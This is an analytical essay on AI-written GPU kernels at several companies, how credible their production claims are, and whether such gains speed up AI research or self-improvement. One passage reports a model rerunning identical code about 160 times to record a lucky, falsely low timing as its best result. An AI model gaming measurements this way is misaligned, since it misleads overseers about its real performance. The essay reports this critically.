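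| Google | 32% on compiled FlashAttention code | Tiling rule for a kernel used to train Gemini | 1% less training time | A rule designed by experts |
| Meta | Correct kernels for all 250 KernelBench tasks | Kernels in the Andromeda advertising model | Over 60% more inference throughput | Compiled code and vendor libraries |
| Cursor | 38% on 235 kernel problems | A kernel for training its coding model | 41% more training throughput | Its own previous training software |

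Cursor's production claim is level 3 evidence, like Google's and Meta's, because Cursor identifies the kernel and the system that uses it. Anthropic's figures come from isolated tests, so they are level 1 evidence at most.

Anthropic does describe other AI-written code that it deployed. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026, and in April it shipped over 800 fixes that made one class of API errors a thousand times rarer. Some of the merged code may well be kernels, but the essay doesn't identify any. The lack of a disclosure is weaker evidence against deployment here than it was for Google's FlashAttention edit, because Anthropic keeps details of its training and serving secret and could be running AI-written kernels without wanting to publicize them.

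The Mythos Preview card has an example of this secrecy. An employee asked the model for a tutorial on adapting GPU optimizations to a different accelerator. The model read the kernel source code but didn't check which solution the production models used, so the tutorial's main point was irrelevant. Anthropic blacked out the solution that the production models do use. Tests of isolated kernels can't detect this kind of mistake, because they always give the model the right code to improve.

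Unlike a deployment, a test can compare many models under the same conditions. Nobody can rank Google's, Meta's and Cursor's AI systems by their production gains, such as Meta's 60% and Google's 1%, because the companies started from different software, used different chips and improved different workloads. Repeating a test can show that a newer model does better than an older one, even if the size of the speedup means little outside the test.

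Deployment is better evidence than a test score that a kernel is useful. A deployed kernel had to improve on software the company was already using and handle the shapes and values that real users or training runs produce. Someone at the company also had to decide that the gain was worth the risk and maintenance. Many generated kernels would fail to meet these requirements, as most of the agents' kernel sets did at first in the *FastKernels* tests.

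### Who wrote Mixture-of-Kittens?

A kernel's use in production doesn't show that an AI system wrote it. The best example is the kernel behind Cursor's 41% figure. *Mixture-of-Kittens* (Sul, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes this kernel in detail. Cursor uses it to train Composer, its coding model, on tens of thousands of GPUs.

Composer is a mixture-of-experts model whose expert subnetworks are spread over many GPUs, so each token's data has to travel to the GPUs that hold its experts and the results have to travel back. The mixture-of-experts layers can take up more than half of training time. Cursor had earlier rewritten their computation kernels, which made the layers 3.5 times as fast and training as a whole 1.5 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, the layers must have taken about 47% of training time before the rewrite. Afterward, communication between GPUs became the limiting factor.

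Mixture-of-Kittens does the computation and the communication in a single kernel. Some of each GPU's processors move tokens while the rest compute. Sul and colleagues explain several decisions that made this fast on NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 closely connected GPUs:

- Many systems have the sending GPU push tokens to the GPU that needs them. In Mixture-of-Kittens, the receiving GPU fetches them. It then knows directly when the data has arrived, without waiting for signals from up to 71 other GPUs. In a small test, this cut the signalling delay from 103 to 18 microseconds.

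- The kernel moves tokens in groups, and the group size matters. For a model with the dimensions of Kimi 2.5, on which Composer 2.5 is based, the forward pass took 5.98 milliseconds with groups of 512 tokens, 3.43 with 2,560 and 3.47 with 4,096. Small groups don't keep the matrix units busy, and large ones make them wait too long for the first tokens.

- Nobody knows in advance how many tokens each GPU will receive. Some systems ask the CPU to reserve the right amount of memory each time, but the CPUs in these racks are slow. Mixture-of-Kittens instead reuses a fixed block of memory in a circle, so the GPU never has to wait for the CPU.

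On 512 GPUs, training speed rose 41%, from 760.9 to 1,070.2 tokens per second per GPU, which cuts the time for the same work by 29%. The baseline was Cursor's previous production software, which already included its own computation kernels and is therefore much harder to beat than plain PyTorch. Cursor has published the kernel and the single-layer tests, which anyone with the same type of rack can repeat. The 41% increase was measured in Cursor's internal training software, which outsiders can't run.

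The post's five human authors say that "with the help of agents" they "worked through the complexity ourselves from scratch." According to Sul and colleagues, AI now writes almost all kernels that perform a single operation, and can produce an excellent one on the first attempt if a person gives it the right design directions. They say that on harder work, such as Mixture-of-Kittens, agents helped a very small team move much faster. They don't say which parts the agents wrote or which ideas, if any, came from them. Cursor's account therefore supports calling the kernel AI-assisted, but not AI-generated.

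The published code wouldn't show whether a person or an agent came up with an idea, because either may have typed in the other's. Google's tiling rule is a simpler case because AlphaEvolve edited a marked function and an automated evaluator scored every version, though engineers chose the problem and built the evaluator.

The 41% also doesn't measure how much the agents contributed, because it compares a new kernel with an old one. If Cursor's engineers would have built the same kernel without agents, the agents' contribution was the time they saved. For example, if the work took four months and would otherwise have taken ten, the agents gave Cursor the same 41% gain six months earlier. Sul and colleagues say that the work went "much faster" but don't give a number of weeks or months.

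Anthropic ran into similar problems when it investigated employees' claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions by itself. The contributions were real, but smaller than people had first thought, or different. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. In others, the credit became less clear once Anthropic reconstructed the timeline. These claims weren't specifically about kernels, but they came from people who worked with the model every day and could ask their colleagues what had happened. Outsiders reading a company's announcement are in a much worse position to judge who did what.

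### Unreported failures and lucky measurements

Companies announce the kernels that worked, and three published successes could have come from five attempts or five hundred. None of the four companies has published the share of its attempted kernels that reached production.

System cards are less selective than production announcements in one respect, because a company that runs the same test on every model tends to publish disappointing results too. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 did worse than the older Sonnet 3.7 on a set of research tasks, and the 2026 card shows the drop in kernel score from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. A production announcement would not normally include such a result, because companies don't deploy a new kernel that is no better than the old one.

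Selection also happens within a single search. Anthropic describes a case in which Mythos Preview ran about 160 more experiments after it had finished optimizing a piece of code, most of them on identical code, to get a lucky measurement. The typical time was 7.58 microseconds, but the model recorded 7.473, about two standard deviations lower, as its new best. If the noise follows a normal distribution, 160 repeats have a 97% chance of producing at least one result that low. The false gain of 1.4% would make no difference to a claimed 399-fold speedup. But it is nearly half the size of AVO's average lead over FlashAttention-4, so researchers who report gains of a few percent need to time the winning kernel again after the search ends.

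An individual's funding proposal, *KernelBench an independent benchmark for AI automated GPU kernel engineering*, suggests that someone other than the AI developers do the testing. Its author publishes a full record of each agent run and checks each result for cheating before adding it to the ranking. Several apparent wins have failed that check. The author also tracks how many tokens the model generated, because a 15-fold speedup means something different if it took 800,000 tokens instead of 100,000. Companies could publish the same information about deployed kernels, though they are unlikely to do so for their most valuable code. A full record would answer many of the questions about Mixture-of-Kittens.

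Secrecy can also make AI systems look less capable than they are, because a developer with an excellent AI-written training kernel may prefer to keep it from competitors. METR noted in 2025 that even Meta and DeepSeek, which released their models openly, didn't release their inference kernels. The published cases leave out failures that companies have no reason to mention, and they may leave out some successes too.

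A test built from production kernels would avoid some of these problems. Yang and colleagues' benchmark, built from Alibaba's live traffic, comes close, and its published results include the models that did badly. If AI developers ran such a test on their own kernels with each new model and published the results, outsiders could see whether scores also rise rapidly against baselines that experts have already optimized.

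## From faster kernels to faster AI research

At recent rates of progress, Google's 1% cut in Gemini's training time saves about three days of AI development. This is a one-time gain that doesn't make later progress faster. For faster kernels to raise the pace of research, companies have to use the saved chip time for research, researchers have to be short of chip time, similar gains have to keep coming, and the resulting models have to be better at finding more of them. There is less evidence for each successive condition. Several companies have reported saving compute, but none has shown that a faster kernel led to a model noticeably better at writing kernels.

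### What a 1% saving is worth in days

AI models improve partly because companies use more chips and partly because algorithmic efficiency rises, which means that reaching the same capability takes less training compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a paper by economists and METR researchers, collects estimates of how fast this efficiency grows. One estimate is threefold a year for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Two others, for the whole training process, are 3.5-fold and tenfold a year.

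If efficiency grows g-fold a year, a change that cuts training time by a fraction x is worth

days of progress = 365 · ln(1/(1 − x)) / ln g

For x = 0.01, this gives 3.3 days at threefold growth, 2.0 days at sixfold and 1.6 days at tenfold, so a fixed saving amounts to fewer days when growth is faster.

A kernel that speeds up training by 1% has the same effect as owning 1% more chips. Strictly speaking, it doesn't change algorithmic efficiency, because the model still needs the same number of arithmetic operations. The conversion still works if capability depends on efficiency multiplied by training compute, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, because a 1% increase in either then has the same effect.

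| Production gain | Days at 3x a year | Days at 6x | Days at 10x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's tiling rule, 1% less training time | 3.3 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Meta's advertising model on MTIA, 25% more training throughput | 74 | 45 | 35 |
| Cursor's mixture-of-experts kernel, 41% more training throughput | 114 | 70 | 54 |

The lower two rows don't measure progress at the frontier, though they look much more impressive. The growth estimates are for language models, so they may not apply to advertising models. Cursor's engineers designed its kernel with help from agents, and they improved on Cursor's own earlier software. If a larger developer already trains that efficiently, Cursor spent its four months catching up.

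Google has published one kernel improvement that cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Halving the training time, and so doubling throughput, would take 69 such savings in succession. Matching a threefold yearly improvement with kernels alone would take 109 a year, or about one every three days.

The effect on the finished model is also small. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Cunningham and colleagues, the score rises by about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of training compute, or 4.5 points per doubling. A 1% gain in training compute therefore adds 0.065 points. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.7, so the kernel adds about a fifteenth of the difference between them.

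### Whether the saved compute goes into research

A company that saves 1% of a 100-day training run can release the model a day sooner. It can also train for the full 100 days and get a slightly better model, or use the day for experiments. It can't do all three with the same saving. It might instead serve more users or buy fewer chips, neither of which directly helps research.

Final training runs may account for little of a company's research compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 10% of its research and development compute for them and 90% for experiments and other training that never reached a public product. If Google divides its compute similarly, the tiling rule saves 0.1% of research compute if it speeds up only final runs, and 1% if it speeds up experiments equally. Google collected the input shapes from the kernel's users and credits the rule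 with helping the Gemini team's "research and engineering velocity", so some experiments probably benefit. But experiments often use smaller models, whose matrices have different shapes, so the gain could differ.

Faster serving helps research less directly. The 60% increase in throughput for Meta's Andromeda model lets the company show more ads with the same GPUs. It speeds up research only if Meta gives the spare GPUs to its researchers or spends the savings on research. AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule recovers 0.7% of resources across all of Google's services, but these are ordinary processor time and memory, much of which may be useless for training a large model.

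In the long run, better models and cheaper serving also help research by bringing in revenue, which pays for chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this feedback loop in their model but expect it to be slower than the loop through algorithms. They also point out that AI companies fund most of their spending with outside investment, so a lower serving bill may have little immediate effect on the research budget.

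### Whether research is short of chips

More chip time helps only if researchers would otherwise have to wait for it. The amount companies spend on experiments suggests that they would. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company divides its research budget efficiently, 1% more of any input raises total research effort by 1% multiplied by that input's share of spending. One estimate they cite puts researchers' salaries at about a third of the cost of developing a model. If compute makes up the rest, 1% more compute for experiments raises research effort by about 0.67%. If progress rose in the same proportion, that would add 2.4 days of progress over a year, on top of the three days from the faster final run.

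Faster inference kernels help labs run more coding agents, as well as more experiments, on the same chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

Chip scarcity makes faster kernels more valuable but limits how much AI researchers can contribute. If experiments are already waiting for chips, a thousand AI researchers would mostly make the queue longer. AI researchers are valuable if the company lacks people to design and interpret experiments, but in that case a 1% saving from faster kernels hardly matters. It is therefore hard to argue that faster kernels and AI researchers will both bring large gains at once, unless better experiments can make up for running fewer. Economists have tried to measure how easily labour and compute can replace each other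 in AI research, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive.

Anthropic leans towards compute, arguing in *When AI builds itself* that large-scale research progress depends mostly on tools and resources, which determine how many experiments a team can run and how quickly. If this is right, kernels matter more than their 1% suggests, but a shortage of chips or electricity could also slow everything else. Anthropic lists such a shortage among the ways the current trend might stall.

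### How close kernels are to the chip's limit

No kernel can do arithmetic faster than the chip's peak rate. Chen and colleagues report that the attention kernel produced by NVIDIA's AVO agent reached up to 1,668 trillion operations per second on a B200 with 16-bit numbers, which is 74% of the chip's published peak of about 2,250 trillion for that format. A kernel running at that peak would be only 1.35 times as fast. The practical limit is lower because attention also includes the softmax step, which the matrix units can't do. If attention took up a hypothetical 20% of a training run, reaching the peak would shorten the run by about 5%.

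The same limit applies to a whole training run. If a run uses 40% of the chips' peak performance, faster code could speed it up by at most a factor of 2.5, which equals ten months of threefold yearly growth or five months of tenfold yearly growth.

Other kinds of algorithmic progress have had far more room for gains than faster kernels. Cunningham and colleagues note that the training time needed to match GPT-2's performance at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. They use kernels as their example of limited potential gains, since a kernel at 50% efficiency can at most double in speed.

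Engineers can get around the limit in two ways. They can lower the precision, which raises the peak because chips process 8-bit and 4-bit numbers faster than 16-bit ones, or they can change the model's design so that it needs less arithmetic. Either change can make the model worse, and someone has to run experiments to find out whether it did, because an evaluator that checks only speed and numerical agreement won't show this.

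Until kernels are tuned for a new chip, users get less from it than they could. For the B200's generation, both cuDNN and FlashAttention-4 needed months of manual work. If training on a new chip started at 50% of peak and climbed steadily to 70% over six months of manual tuning, for example, it would average 60%. An agent that reached 70% almost immediately would give the company a sixth more computing from the same chips over those six months, or one extra month's worth.

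With new hardware every 12 to 18 months, as at Meta, this would raise average compute by 5% to 8%, several times what Google saved with its tiling rule. Each new generation would bring a similar gain, but the gains wouldn't compound, because each chip has its own tuning problem and its own limit. The example also favors the agent, because engineers can often start tuning before large numbers of the chips arrive, and an agent can't time its kernels until it has some chips to run them on.

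AI can also help raise the limit itself. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, designs better chips, or builds more chips with the help of robots. Kernels belong to the software loop, and the TPU design work that Novikov and colleagues describe belongs to the chip-design loop. That loop has more room for improvement but is slow, since a new chip often takes years to design.

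### What the engineers do instead

Saving engineers' time is a separate benefit from saving compute. Google reports that AlphaEvolve replaced weeks or months of engineering with days of automated search, which would matter even if the new rule were no faster than the old one.

Large AI companies probably employ few kernel engineers, though none says how many. METR estimated in 2025 that inference optimization takes about five engineer-years for each model architecture. At a hypothetical company with 1,000 technical staff, that is 0.5% of the staff's work for a year. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. A company that doubles its staff every year grows by 0.5% in under three days.

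Counting hours understates the benefit, however, because few people can write fast kernels and a company can't easily hire more of them. Novikov and colleagues say that Google's kernel engineers can now spend their time on more strategic, higher-level optimization. That work may yield larger gains than choosing a better tile size, but it is still performance work, and doing it doesn't turn the engineers into researchers with new ideas for training models.

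The delay may matter more than the labour. If a training run can't start until a kernel is ready, each week of tuning postpones the model by a week. If the run can start with a slower kernel, as was apparently possible with the Gemini kernel, finishing the tuning early only brings forward a 1% saving in training time. Getting that saving two months earlier saves about 0.6 days of training.

Faster tuning could help research most by giving new model designs a fair test. A researcher who invents a variant of attention has to compare it with standard attention, whose kernels engineers have tuned for years. With a slow kernel, the variant looks slow and the researcher may drop it. The AVO agent adapted its kernel to grouped-query attention in only 30 minutes. If researchers can get a decent kernel in an afternoon, they will plausibly give more unusual designs a fair test, but no company has published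 a count of designs that it tested or adopted because an agent wrote the kernel.

### Whether better models find the next gains

There is good evidence that better language models write better kernels. AlphaEvolve did worse on a mathematical test when its developers replaced its models with a small one. Coding agents' results against production kernels also improved a lot during 2026. AVO runs on Claude Opus 4.6 inside a general coding agent that NVIDIA didn't modify for kernel work, so NVIDIA can expect AVO to improve whenever it switches to a better model.

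But this doesn't show that kernels improve themselves. Claude Opus 4.6 was better than earlier models because of more compute, better data and many other changes, and AVO's kernels didn't contribute. A self-improvement loop requires the faster kernel to contribute to the next model, and 0.065 ECI points is a tiny contribution.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much of a gain feeds back into further gains by multiplying three quantities: the return to research effort, the rise in research effort per ECI point, and the 6.5 ECI points per unit of log compute. They set the return to research effort at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year. Feedback then sustains an acceleration by itself if each ECI point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

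Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly found that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff have since estimated that AI makes them about four times as productive, which works out to 9% per point, compounded over 16 points. To reach the 15% threshold, AI would have had to make them roughly ten times as productive.

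At 9%, a 1% gain in effective compute would eventually lead to another 0.6% through better models, then another 0.3%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. Google's three days would become about eight, spread over several generations of models. At 15%, each round would add as much as the one before, so the gains would never die out.

Even 9% is probably too high as an average for the period. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold estimate very likely exaggerated, and it applies only to people, who are one input to research. If labour is a third of research spending and compute doesn't grow, making people four times as productive multiplies research effort by 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. That is 3% per point, which would raise Google's 1% to only 1.2%. But the latest models may add more per point than the average since early 2025, because agents can now take over whole tasks. In a note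 about the paper, METR (2026) calls the calibration "very loose" and says it can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The gains could also come in bursts. Suppose training costs consist of two parts, and AI improves only one of them. Cunningham and colleagues write the overall efficiency A as

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

where A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two parts. This is Amdahl's law again, applied to a research programme instead of a program. If the parts cost the same at first and AI makes the second ten times as efficient, the total improves 1.8 times. At a hundred times, it improves 1.98 times, and it can never reach 2. Kernels are a natural candidate for the part that improves first, because a machine can check them cheaply. Progress could therefore speed up for a while and then slow down, unless AI also gets better at work that is harder to check, such as choosing a model's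 architecture.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that AI growth can't approach infinity in finite time unless the time each round of the loop takes shrinks rapidly towards zero. In 2025, Google said each round of its own loop took months. The tiling rule shortens the training part of that loop by 1%.

Progress can also speed up without becoming self-amplifying. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of feedback with how quickly further progress gets harder, much as epidemiologists ask whether each infection causes more than one other. In its simplest model, higher research productivity speeds up progress without changing whether improvements amplify themselves. A company with excellent kernels could stay ahead of its competitors for years without its improvements becoming self-amplifying.

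Besides reducing running time, kernel work could provide training data for the next model. In 2025, Novikov and colleagues suggested training future Gemini models to reproduce what AlphaEvolve achieves through long searches. A model trained this way might write a good kernel on the first attempt and apply the same skill to other engineering problems. Because a search produces thousands of scored programs to learn from, this could help more than the 1% reduction in Gemini's training time. Google hasn't reported how much it has gained from such training, if it has done any.

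### What company-wide measures show

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much AI speeds up their research as a whole. These figures don't isolate the effect of faster kernels, but they show whether AI is speeding up research overall.

In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median respondent estimated that they produced four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI model. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. Technical workers in a METR survey estimated gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

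Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, uses the eightfold rise in code to argue that coding agents alone have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. His calculation assumes that each line is as good and as concise as before 2025, and he says that others at METR disagree. The assumption is doubtful. In late 2025, many Anthropic employees still thought Claude's code was worse than human code, and some of the extra code does work that nobody would otherwise have done, such as long-postponed cleanup.

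Staff estimates are also weak evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses a risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026, cites METR's own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. But it also criticizes the report for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. Kernel tuning is the kind of work that such partial automation would include.

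Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures how much of the work AI does, not how fast the work goes. Its scale runs from AL0, where AI has no part in a task, to AL5, where AI works without a human. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development was at AL4 in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and that none of the measured work was at AL5. Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to rate AI's work is risky.

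Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, calls the index the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. It shows that researchers have handed a great deal of work to AI in six months, but it measures a share of work rather than a speedup. If 26% of the work took people no time and the rest took as long as before, they would get 1.35 times as much done. The true factor could be higher, because AI also helps with most of the remaining work, or lower, because people still have to supervise the AI. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has already become the constraint at Anthropic, which the company describes as an example of Amdahl's law.

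In *Research acceleration*, its September 2026 post on automating research, OpenAI reports that its researchers contribute code faster and run more experiments, and says it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. But it too warns that overall progress probably won't keep pace with these measures, because AI research has many potential bottlenecks.

Evidence about research judgment is the most relevant to whether AI can get past those bottlenecks. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions, deliberately choosing ones where the researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked whether Claude or the researcher had proposed the better next step. Mythos Preview won 64% of the time, compared with 51% for Claude Opus 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues cite the result as evidence for acceleration but don't mention how the moments were chosen. The improvement between models is informative,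 but because of that selection, the 64% doesn't mean that Claude usually has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers.

### Self-improvement or ordinary optimization?

Much of the disagreement about AlphaEvolve is about what "recursive self-improvement" means. METR notes that some people use the term for any feedback from AI into AI development, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for AI that improves itself without people. The Gemini kernel meets the first definition, since a Gemini model helped make Gemini's training cheaper, but it doesn't come close to meeting the other two. Cunningham and colleagues point out that almost any technology could meet the first definition. Engineers have long used computers to design better computers, for example.

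The kernel's effect can therefore fairly be called ordinary optimization. Choosing tile sizes is a familiar engineering task, the gain was 1%, and compilers and autotuners had already automated work that experts once did by hand. Those who see an early self-improvement loop can agree that the gain is small and still think it matters, because the tool has changed. Unlike an autotuner, AlphaEvolve and AVO get better when someone trains a larger language model, and the same models also write training code, run experiments and propose hypotheses.

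The claim that AI can speed up AI research more broadly needs evidence from outside kernel work. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude-based agents had worked on an open AI safety problem: how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of compute. As in kernel work, a machine could score the results. But people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

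Sceptics also question the companies' motives. *RSI Is the New AGI* (2026) quotes Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, who saw some marketing in Anthropic's essay but also a lot of sincere belief. Anthropic sells the models whose usefulness it describes, which is a reason to discount figures that only Anthropic can check. This commercial interest is a weaker reason to discount its caveats, because they make its models look less impressive.

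Forecasts differ widely. In a 2025 METR study, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median forecaster with a strong track record gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without help. The two questions are different because, if chips remained scarce, a system could build its successor without tripling the pace of progress.

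Companies could settle part of the dispute with data they already have. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI agents, and what share of their technical advances AI produced. For kernels, companies could report the total training time saved each year, split by whether AI systems or engineers found the savings. This would show whether the 1% was an isolated success or one of many.
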